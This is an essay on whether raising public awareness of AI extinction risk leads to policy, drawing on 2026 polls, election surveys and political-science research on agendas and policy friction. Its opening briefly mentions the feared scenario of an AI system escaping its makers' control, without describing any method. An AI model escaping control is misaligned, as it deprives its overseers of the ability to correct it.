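# Does raising public awareness of AI extinction risk lead to policy action?

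## The claim that low public awareness holds back AI safety policy

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Most news about AI is about job losses, fraud and faked images, which are separate problems. People who work on extinction risk usually have in mind an AI system that escapes its makers' control, or one that helps somebody build a weapon such as an engineered virus. Many of them think governments have done far too little about it, and campaigners often blame low public awareness. They argue that politicians answer to voters, and voters do not press for a solution to a problem they have never heard of.

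The awareness claim is that low public awareness is the main limit on policy on AI extinction risk. Whether it is right affects how campaigners should use a good deal of money and effort. If it is, they should put their next dollar into articles, podcasts and public events. Otherwise, that dollar would do more elsewhere, and some critics think publicity can do damage. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which matters because laws there are unusually easy to block.

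### Who makes the claim

The Existential Risk Observatory, a foundation started in Amsterdam in May 2021, aims to reduce extinction risks by informing public debate. At its launch, the founders said wider awareness would bring more talent, money and institutes to the field, make it more diverse, and give the risk a higher priority. They did not include legislation among these benefits, but the director, Otto Barten, did in a later funding appeal, where he called low awareness "a major reason" why bills such as SB 1047 do not pass.

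SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, is an awkward example for the claim that low public awareness holds back AI safety policy. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Low awareness is harder to defend as an explanation for one governor's veto than for a legislature's indifference.

In 2026 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the argument in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. It reported that the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as an extinction risk had risen from 7% in December 2022 to 34%, and added that higher awareness seems to make regulation significantly more likely. The survey is evidence of the rise in awareness, but not of the disputed effect on regulation.

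Others agree that low awareness is the bottleneck but disagree about whose awareness matters most. In July 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that the people who most need convincing are the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide, and estimated that most of them have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The essay treats public pressure as a second, mostly separate route. It also acknowledges that CeSIA does this kind of persuasion professionally. Ruthenis (2025) argued in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* for directing effort at the general public instead, because the people running the relevant parts of the US government had made up their minds and only an informed public could put pressure on them.

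Another version of the claim attributes inaction to the public's other priorities more than to a lack of knowledge. Stone (2024), in *The Public Doesn't Care About Your Tech Policy, And That's A Problem*, reported on conversations with nearly 100 politicians in several countries. They broadly agreed that AI needed more transparency and accountability, but often hesitated to act without clear signs of public pressure. Their constituents were thinking about prices. Stone was writing about technology policy in general, but the distinction between not knowing about an issue and having other priorities also applies to extinction risk.

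### The five premises

Spelled out, the awareness claim needs five things to be true.

1. Few people think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction.
2. Telling them about the risk raises their concern and the priority they give it.
3. Higher priority puts the issue on the government's agenda, meaning the set of issues to which it is paying serious attention.
4. That attention produces binding rules.
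5. The rules address extinction risk, and they last.

Campaigners have mostly gathered evidence on the first two. Barten, for example, reported that between 34% and 50% of readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading one of the foundation's articles, and that about half of the effect persisted. These figures are imprecise because each article's survey covered 50 people, and they measure awareness rather than how much priority readers give the issue.

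The first premise may also be going out of date. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* wrote that the job of raising awareness was "just about accomplished", since a quarter of the public listed AI among its top three extinction risks. The Observatory itself thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

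Someone can accept that public awareness of the risk is growing and still think that something else limits policy. There are three main candidates. One is that public interest rises quickly but fades before a law passes. Another is that the parties take opposite sides once an issue becomes prominent, and each blocks the other. The third is that organised interests (companies, trade bodies, unions and advocacy groups) have the staff and money to influence policy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed progress. Federal policy had recently moved in the opposite direction, removing barriers for industry. Support for AI rules in general doesn't imply support for rules to prevent extinction, but the gap between public opinion and policy is hard to attribute to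 a lack of awareness.

Campaigners pay the least attention to the requirement that the rules address extinction risk, which may be the weakest part of the argument. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes politically prominent, policy on it depends more on the economic mood and older grievances than on the merits of the proposal. A politician who already campaigns against big corporations, for example, will make AI part of that campaign. Leicht grants that a loud, mixed coalition can block proposals, and cites the defeat of proposed moratoria on AI regulation, where shared dislike of the proposal was enough. Writing a good law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes more agreement. This is an essayist's judgement supported by a few recent cases, and the effect has not been measured.

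*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes making AI a more prominent political issue through worries about jobs and children, rather than extinction risk, in the hope of creating demand for structural measures. Even if this makes AI more prominent, the resulting laws could address jobs and children without including those measures.

### Awareness, concern, salience and priority

Arguments about "what the public thinks" often slide between four different things. Imagine a nurse in Ohio who answers four survey questions.

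Suppose a pollster asks a voter four questions. The pollster first asks her to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and she writes nuclear war, a pandemic and AI. She has *awareness*, because she knows that people discuss the risk as real and she named it without a prompt. The pollster then asks how worried she is that AI could wipe out humanity, and she says "somewhat worried." This is *concern*, which pollsters measure by raising the subject themselves. When asked how much a candidate's position on AI will count in her vote, next to taxes, health care and abortion, she says hardly at all. The issue therefore has low *salience*, the weight an issue carries relative to others, especially when people judge politicians. Finally, the pollster asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, and she says the cost of living. Her answer shows *priority*,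 the rank people give an issue when they must choose.

A campaign could honestly count this nurse as a success, and her senator could just as honestly ignore her.

Salience and priority are the pair that researchers themselves mix up, because they have long used the "most important problem" question to measure both. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pulled them apart with a standard model of voting. A voter's satisfaction U with a politician depends on how far the politician stands from the voter on each issue j:

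U = a + B × Σ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ

Here S is what the voter wants, Q is the politician's position, and b is the issue's importance, meaning the weight the voter gives it. The weights add up to 1. The constant a is a baseline, and B is negative, so satisfaction falls as the distance between S and Q grows. The exponent x lets large gaps count more than proportionally. An issue is a problem to the degree that what people get differs from what they want. An "important problem" is the product of that distance and the issue's importance, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

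Suppose the nurse gives the cost of living a weight of 0.4 and sees a gap of 5, for a product of 2, while AI gets a weight of 0.1 and a gap of 8, for a product of 0.8. If prices then settle and the cost-of-living gap shrinks to 1, its product falls to 0.4 and AI ranks above it, though she cares about AI no more than before. Real answers behave somewhat like this. In Gallup data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps, since Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar.

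The wording of survey questions is a further difficulty, and a serious one for extinction risk. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011, *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*) randomly gave American adults one of four versions of a question. When it asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. That rose to 7% when it asked about the world today, and to 14% when it asked about the world in the future. The last version asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop it, and 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named anything else. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% in the first version to 10% in the last.

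The usual survey question is about the country today, so it will tend to understate how seriously people take human extinction, which is a worldwide problem that lies in the future. The experiment did not test whether politicians respond to people's answers about the future, and voters choosing a senator may well be thinking about the country today.

### From a hearing to an enforced law

"Policy action" can mean a hearing, a bill, committee approval, a floor vote, an enacted law, or enforcement of that law. Much disagreement about whether campaigns are working comes from people looking at different stages. For example, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, that would make developers test frontier AI for loss of control before release. Enforcement is the last stage, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warns that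 even the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, could end without meaningful penalties if officials lack the will to impose them.

In the US Congress, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives or the Senate goes to the relevant committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the bill and vote on it. Usually the committee does nothing, and the bill dies there. If the committee approves the bill, the chamber's leaders still have to schedule a vote of the full chamber. The House decides by simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills by refusing to let debate end (the filibuster), and ending debate then takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

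Political scientists use the term "policy friction" for rules and veto points that stop attention from turning into decisions. The American system has a lot of it. For example, forty-one senators can block a bill that most voters support. In a parliamentary system, a government with a secure majority faces less friction, so a finding that public attention doesn't lead to policy in the United States may not hold in Britain or Canada.

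A state can pass its own laws while Congress is stuck, though its governor can veto them. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. (People also use the word for federal actions short of a new law that block state rules.) But a preemption bill has to get past the same committees and filibuster as a safety bill.

Money influences AI policy mainly through lobbying and elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It can use its funds to advertise for or against legislators who back AI rules.

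### When is a limit binding?

Public awareness of AI extinction risk can be low without being what holds policy back. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised poor countries facing long lists of recommended reforms to target the "binding constraint", the one whose easing has the largest direct effect, rather than simply the biggest distortion. For example, lifting a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will achieve little if nobody wants to invest in the country. In AI policy, the binding constraint is the limit whose removal would change the outcome even if the other limits stayed in place. A poll showing that most people are unaware of the risk does not settle whether low awareness is that limit.

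The importance of awareness depends on how the links combine. Suppose each link is scored from 0 to 1 for how well it works, with invented scores of 0.3 for awareness, 0.6 for getting onto the agenda, and 0.1 for passage into law.

If the links multiply, the result is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018, and doubling awareness to 0.6 doubles it to 0.036. If the weakest link sets the result, the result is passage's 0.1, and doubling awareness doesn't change it.

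Economists have used both models. *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2007) discusses Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, which multiplies the chances of success at each task and is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones replaces Kremer's model with a formula that can give more or less extra weight to the worst-performing input. At the extreme, only the worst input counts. The harmonic mean is an intermediate case, in which low scores pull the result down but don't wholly determine it.

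| Invented scores | Links multiply | Harmonic mean | Weakest link decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.018 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| Awareness doubled to 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| Passage doubled to 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.300 | 0.2 |

Only the changes within each column are meaningful. When the links multiply, doubling awareness has the same effect as doubling the odds of passage, so a campaigner should pick whichever is cheaper. With the harmonic mean, doubling awareness improves the result by one eighth, compared with one half for doubling the odds of passage. When the result depends only on the weakest link, raising awareness has no effect until the odds of passage rise above 0.3, because awareness then becomes the weakest link.

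The dispute over the awareness claim is partly about whether the multiplication model or the weakest-link model fits. The multiplication model fits if each extra bit of public interest gives a bill another chance, such as another sponsor, another hearing, or another try next year. The weakest-link model fits if a fixed group of senators or a well-funded industry will block the bill however many people have heard of the risk.

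Changing one link may also change another, an effect that none of the columns includes. Hausmann and colleagues include it in their own theory, in which easing one constraint can worsen another and even leave a country worse off. Ruthenis expects awareness to improve the odds of passage, since it gives politicians a reason to act. If doubling awareness also doubled passage, the multiplied result would rise fourfold, to 0.072, and the weakest-link result would double. Leicht fears something closer to the reverse. If doubling awareness split the parties and cut passage from 0.1 to 0.04, the multiplied result would fall to 0.0144, below where it began.

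## What polls show about awareness, concern and priority

The awareness claim assumes that few people think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. American surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of whether that is true. In one online sample, about a third of people named AI unprompted. When another pollster raised the subject, about three quarters said they were concerned. Yet only about one American in a hundred calls computers or technology the country's most important problem. These results are compatible because each comes from a different kind of question.

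### Awareness: what people name unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same open question five times since December 2022. Respondents list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years." They count as aware if they write AI, "robots" or "computers," but not if they write only "technology." The table gives the results and a margin of error for each change, calculated here from samples of 300 people.

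| Survey | Named AI | Change | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | ±4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | ±5.5 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | ±6.3 points |
| About August 2026 | 34% | +10 points | ±7.2 points |

A poll of 300 randomly chosen people will differ from the true figure by chance. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who give a given answer and n is the number of people polled. For 34% of 300 people, that is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300), or 2.7 points. About 95% of the time, the poll result is within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, which here means 5.4 points either way. The margin for the December 2025 figure is 4.8 points.

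The latest rise, from 24% to 34%, exceeds sampling error. The two standard errors combine to √(2.7² + 2.5²) = 3.7 points, and the rise is 2.7 times as large. If awareness had not changed, two random samples would differ by this much less than once in a hundred tries. The rise from 7% to 34% exceeds sampling error many times over. Only the step from 12% to 15% falls within its margin of error.

The Observatory also thinks awareness is now rising faster, though it rightly calls this conclusion more speculative. Awareness rose by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 15 points a year after that. But both rates depend on the December 2025 survey. If its 300 respondents happened to include too few who named AI, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. Allowing for this, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two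 rates about one time in seven.

These calculations assume a random sample, which the Observatory did not have. It recruited people through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up for paid studies, and it reports no weighting to make them resemble the population. According to *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026), Pew Research Center mails invitations to randomly chosen households from a list that covers at least 90% of the population, then weights the answers by age, education, party and many other characteristics. Pew's cumulative response rate is 3%, so its results still depend heavily on the weighting.

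The direction of change is much more reliable than the 34% figure itself. People who take paid surveys online probably come across AI more than other people do, which would make the 34% too high. If that bias has stayed the same since 2022, it has little effect on the trend. But if Prolific's volunteers have been answering more and more studies about AI, part of the rise may have happened on Prolific and not in the country. Calculations based on sample size can't detect this. The Observatory also says that some participants plainly don't take its questions seriously, and it does not regard the 34% as very meaningful by itself.

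The question can also miss people who know about the risk from AI. Someone who ranks it fourth, after nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, counts as unaware. The figure for AI can therefore rise simply because people worry less about another threat and have room to list AI.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had this problem in Britain when it put a nearly identical question to 1,452 British adults on Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI. The researchers suspected that this was partly because fewer of them used a line on climate change.

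The closest American figure in date is the 15% from April 2024, but it is unweighted, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller than it looks. The British survey also predates the American jump of 2026, so it can't show whether a similar rise followed in Britain.

Rethink Priorities compared its 9% with a 2023 survey in which YouGov gave British people a list of possible causes of extinction. About 17% picked AI, even though YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen only about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the later survey gave three. Rethink Priorities offered two guesses about why a list nearly doubles the figure. People may not think of AI until they see it listed, and then find it plausible, or they may have thought of it already but feared it would look silly to write down. The first group needs information, but the second already has it and might need only a sign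 that other people take the risk seriously.

### Concern: what people say when asked

Prompted questions about AI and extinction get much higher percentages, but these depend on how strong a claim respondents must accept. The highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is a low bar, because a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

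YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and only 14% were very concerned. Slightly more, 45%, were not concerned. The wording may have lowered the share who were concerned, because the question asked about what will happen rather than what could, and didn't mention AI.

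The figure is lower still when a poll asks directly about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The pollsters used different samples and dates, so wording may not explain the whole spread from 73% to 27%. The spread is still a good reason to distrust any single figure for how many people "fear extinction."

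Headlines exaggerate the results further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), which attributes its poll to Politico, seem to cover the same poll as the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune describes about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk," which does not necessarily mean they are terrified.

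Polls give mixed evidence on whether concern has grown along with awareness. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about extinction rose between 2023 and 2026, but the increase came from liberals, while conservatives' views barely changed. Pew asks about AI in general: whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. Pew's figure was therefore no higher in 2026 than in 2023, although the Observatory's awareness figure nearly tripled over roughly the same three years.

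Other pollsters found that negative views of AI rose in the past year. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in polling by Bentley University and Gallup thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Attitudes in that series had been improving for two years before this rise. The evidence on trends is still mixed, as *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of British and American opinion research, found in 2025.

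Part of the disagreement may arise because Pew's question measures whether people are more concerned than excited, not how concerned they are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and has since become seriously alarmed would give the same answer both times. Pew's results could therefore stay flat even if people who were already worried have become more worried.

Whatever the trend, more Americans view AI negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys because he distrusted the wording of any one of them. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though wording did change the numbers. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% chose the positive one. Other polls from the autumn of 2026 had similar results. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans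 thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that most Americans called AI bad for society. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans preferred to slow development but not stop it.

None of those last questions measures concern about extinction. A teacher annoyed by machine-written essays and a father worried about his daughter's job prospects can both answer "too fast." Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans in the university's survey worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

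Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's current impact on society negative and 10% called it positive, and the United States ranked among the most pessimistic countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported a similar pattern from an international Gallup study, in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Campaigners in other countries therefore can't assume that three-quarters of their own public is already concerned.

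### Priority: what people put first

Gallup's monthly "most important problem" question is the usual test of priority. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,200 American adults and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answered in their own words and could name more than one problem.

Gallup's published table has no row for AI. The closest row, "Advancement of computers/technology," reached 1% in April, August and September 2026 and stayed below half a percent in the other months from January to September. In a sample of 1,200, half a percent is six people, so the apparent rise at the end of the summer could come from a handful of interviews. By comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership in September, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

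Gallup may have counted some people who had AI in mind under other categories. For instance, it could have put a worker who said "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. Only 1% of people were in that category in September, so it can't include many of them. The question's wording matters more, because asking about this country today reduces mentions of future, worldwide problems, as Yeager and colleagues found with global warming.

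An issue can also score very low on this question even when most people consider it a very big problem. In April 2026, 3% of Gallup's respondents named health care as the most important problem, and 2% named the federal deficit. That same month, Pew asked people how big a problem each issue on a list was. Gracia and Shepard reported that 73% called the affordability of health care a very big problem, and 64% said so of the deficit. Gallup's 3% is therefore not evidence that Americans don't care about medical bills, or that politicians can ignore them. AI was not among the thirteen problems in Pew's results, so it has no comparable rating. In September, after decades of environmental campaigning, the environment, pollution and climate change got a combined 1% from Gallup, the same as computers and technology.

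### The midterms: 56% or 1%

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters differed most for the congressional elections of November 2026. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A few days later, Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal had surveyed voters after the election, said at a Newsweek event that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

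Voters can care about AI without considering it the most important issue. Suppose every voter has five issues in mind and ranks AI fifth. Pollsters may find that AI matters to 100% of voters if they ask about each issue separately, but they will find that nobody chooses it if they ask for the single most important issue.

NBC's results look much like this. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) lists the shares of voters who called each issue a crucial or major factor: 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centres. These add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. Because voters gave these ratings so freely, 56% is a weak score. Buchanan's word "option" suggests that Cygnal instead had voters choose from a list, where choosing one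 issue meant passing over others.

In NBC's October poll, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

The cleanest evidence on the effect of question format comes from TrueDot.ai, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election. OpenAI paid for the survey, so questions that make data centres look unimportant call for some caution. Still, TrueDot split its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. Because the split was random, the wording must account for nearly all the difference between the halves. Lundry's account gives the results, shown here next to the other election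 surveys.

| Survey | What the pollster wanted to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor were AI and data centres? | 56% crucial or major (23% crucial) |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor were AI data centres? | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half | How much did positions on data centres influence your vote? | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half | Did they influence it at all, and if so how much? | 33% said they did |
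| TrueDot | Which issue mattered most to your vote? | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

Asking a yes-or-no question first lowered the figure by 24 points. When asked how much an issue mattered, many people will give it some credit out of politeness or because the question implies that it deserves some. Many of them will say it didn't matter if they have an easy way to do so. Asking for a single top issue then removes nearly everyone who is left. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), by far the largest sample in the table among those for which a size is known. Its result for "crucial" is close to NBC's 23%, so the two big Election Day surveys roughly agree once the "major" answers are excluded. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports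 a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

Reason argues that even 3% naming data centres as a top issue is a large change, since nobody would have done so in 2024, and that anger about electricity prices probably counts towards the cost of living in these polls. This is a fair argument about data centres, but it is weak evidence that voters want Congress to act on extinction risk, for example by requiring safety tests on frontier models, because the anger is mostly about something else. When TrueDot asked what worried voters most about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harms from AI, a category that covers much more than extinction.

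People can support regulating AI even when other issues decide their vote. AI did not decide the vote of Cygnal's respondents, but according to Buchanan, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

### Which of the three is still low

Of awareness, concern and priority, priority is clearly the one that is still low. Awareness was low in 2022 but no longer is, at least in the United States, though two-thirds of the Observatory's latest sample still didn't name AI. Concern is high in polls with nearly any wording that mentions a possible threat. The first premise of the awareness claim is therefore much weaker than when campaigners began making the claim.

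It remains uncertain whether more awareness would raise priority. Jain's poll is unusually useful on this point because the same voters answered questions about extinction risk and about their top issues. Of all voters polled, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues. About 2% did both, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

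About 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27) made AI a top-two issue, compared with about 5% of everybody else (4 out of 73). These shares are approximate because of rounding, but the gap is small either way. If people who came to believe in the risk behaved like those who already do, a campaign that persuaded another tenth of all voters would raise the share who put AI in their top two by about 0.2 points. A comparison at one point in time can't prove they would, because people who change their minds after a campaign or an accident may care more than people who have quietly held the belief for years. For now, though, expecting extinction seems to have little to do with how Americans rank the issues.

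## When public attention changes policy: evidence from other issues

Even if a campaign persuaded far more Americans to put AI near the top of their list of problems, the issue would still have to reach the government's agenda and then lead to binding rules for the awareness claim to hold. AI policy is too new to test either step well, but political scientists have spent about fifty years testing both on oil spills, defence spending, gun control and hundreds of other issues, mostly in the United States. They have found that attention moves easily from the news to the public and fairly easily from the public to congressional hearings, but is much harder to turn into laws.

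### From the news to the government

During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw (1972, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*) asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. They compared the answers with what those voters' newspapers, magazines and television news covered. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. That figure is too high to take at face value, because it rests on a handful of broad issues in one town, and editors may have covered what voters already cared about.

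Experiments have since dealt with the worry about editors. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, 1982) paid people in New Haven to watch the evening news for a week, and secretly edited the broadcasts so that one group saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defences. That group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before the week and second afterwards. Outside the laboratory, King, Schneer and White (*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, 2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote extra posts on those policy areas equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. So even small outlets can get people talking about a policy area, at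 least for a few days.

Officials seem to take less notice of the news than the public does. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) draws on 247 interviews, conducted between 1976 and 1979, with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport. Interviewees treated the media as important in 26% of the interviews and interest groups as important in 84%. Kingdon thought that reporters dropped stories too quickly to have much influence, and that they mostly covered what officials were already doing.

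Kingdon's explanation of how issues rise is better known than these counts. He described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a worsening statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years and drop the ones that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the national mood and organised pressure. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts. It soon closes, so somebody has to have a proposal ready.

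In Kingdon's theory, the public has some influence over which problems the government takes up, but very little over the solutions. Around 1970, for instance, President Nixon's administration wanted its own health policy because medical costs were rising and Democrats were proposing national insurance. It adopted an idea that Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor, had been promoting: prepaid group medical practices, which he called health maintenance organizations. Congress passed a law to support these organizations in 1973. Voters were worried about doctors' bills, but they had not been asking for this solution.

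The theory is easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because a historian can then find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood. It is harder to count the times when all three were present but no law passed.

### Why decisions come in bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1993) dealt with this difficulty by following issues for decades, including the quiet years. They found long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. In the quiet periods, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies runs a policy, and outsiders stay out because the policy has a favourable public image.

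Nuclear power is their best-known case. In the 1950s, most Americans who thought about it associated it with cheap, clean energy. One agency and one congressional committee, both friendly to the industry, controlled the policy. From the late 1960s, critics drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to other committees, the courts and state regulators. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Public attention was not the only cause, since construction costs were soaring and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected.

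In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner attributed such bursts to policy friction. To illustrate, suppose the pressure to change a policy varies from year to year along a bell curve. Without friction, policy changes follow the same curve. With friction, institutions ignore any pressure below some threshold and respond in full to any pressure above it. The table shows the result, with the threshold in standard deviations of the yearly pressure. Kurtosis measures how much rare, extreme cases dominate a distribution, and a bell curve scores 3.

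| Threshold | Years with no change | Kurtosis of policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.0 |
| 1 standard deviation | 68% | 4.5 |
| 2 standard deviations | 95% | 24.1 |

Small changes become zero, which gives the distribution its sharp peak. Large changes remain, and they are much bigger than the typical year's change, which gives it long tails. If ignored pressure also accumulates, the bursts get bigger. With one unit of pressure a year and a threshold of five, nothing happens for four years, and then policy moves by five units at once. Yearly changes in US federal budget categories look much more like the bottom of this table than the top.

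Friction also grows as a proposal moves through government. A committee chair can usually hold a hearing at will, but a law has to get past every veto point. A budget does too, and it also has to divide limited money among competing uses. Jones and Baumgartner found that the number of hearings and bills on an issue changes fairly smoothly, while spending changes in the sharpest bursts. *Representation and American Governing Institutions* (Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson, 2009) compared the public's answers to the "most important problem" question with ten kinds of government activity. The more friction an activity involved, the less closely it followed the public's priorities. This is good evidence for the third premise of the awareness claim. It also means that campaigners can infer rather little about a law's chances from a well-attended hearing.

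Veto points aren't the only source of friction. Breunig and Koski (2009, *Punctuated Budgets and Governors' Institutional Powers*) found sharper bursts of budget change in American states whose governors had more power over the budget. Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017, *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*) found the same in authoritarian countries, where few people can veto anything. A likely reason is that leaders have limited attention, and those with fewer rivals and journalists bringing them bad news can ignore a problem for longer.

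### Which disasters change policy

A sudden disaster can draw policymakers' attention to an issue. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland defined potential focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse harm could follow, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. He studied congressional attention after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

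The policy response to a disaster depended heavily on who was already organised when it struck. Seismologists and engineers had formed a community that used hearings after earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes also did a lot of damage and got a lot of coverage, but no comparable group existed for them. Witnesses therefore talked mostly about relief money, and hardly anyone came to Washington with a plan to make the next hurricane less destructive.

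Oil spill law shows the same pattern. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for spills for some fourteen years, so many draft bills already existed. One of the main sticking points was whether a federal law should preempt stricter state laws. The Oil Pollution Act passed its final votes 360 to 0 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and became law seventeen months after the spill. It left states free to set stricter rules.

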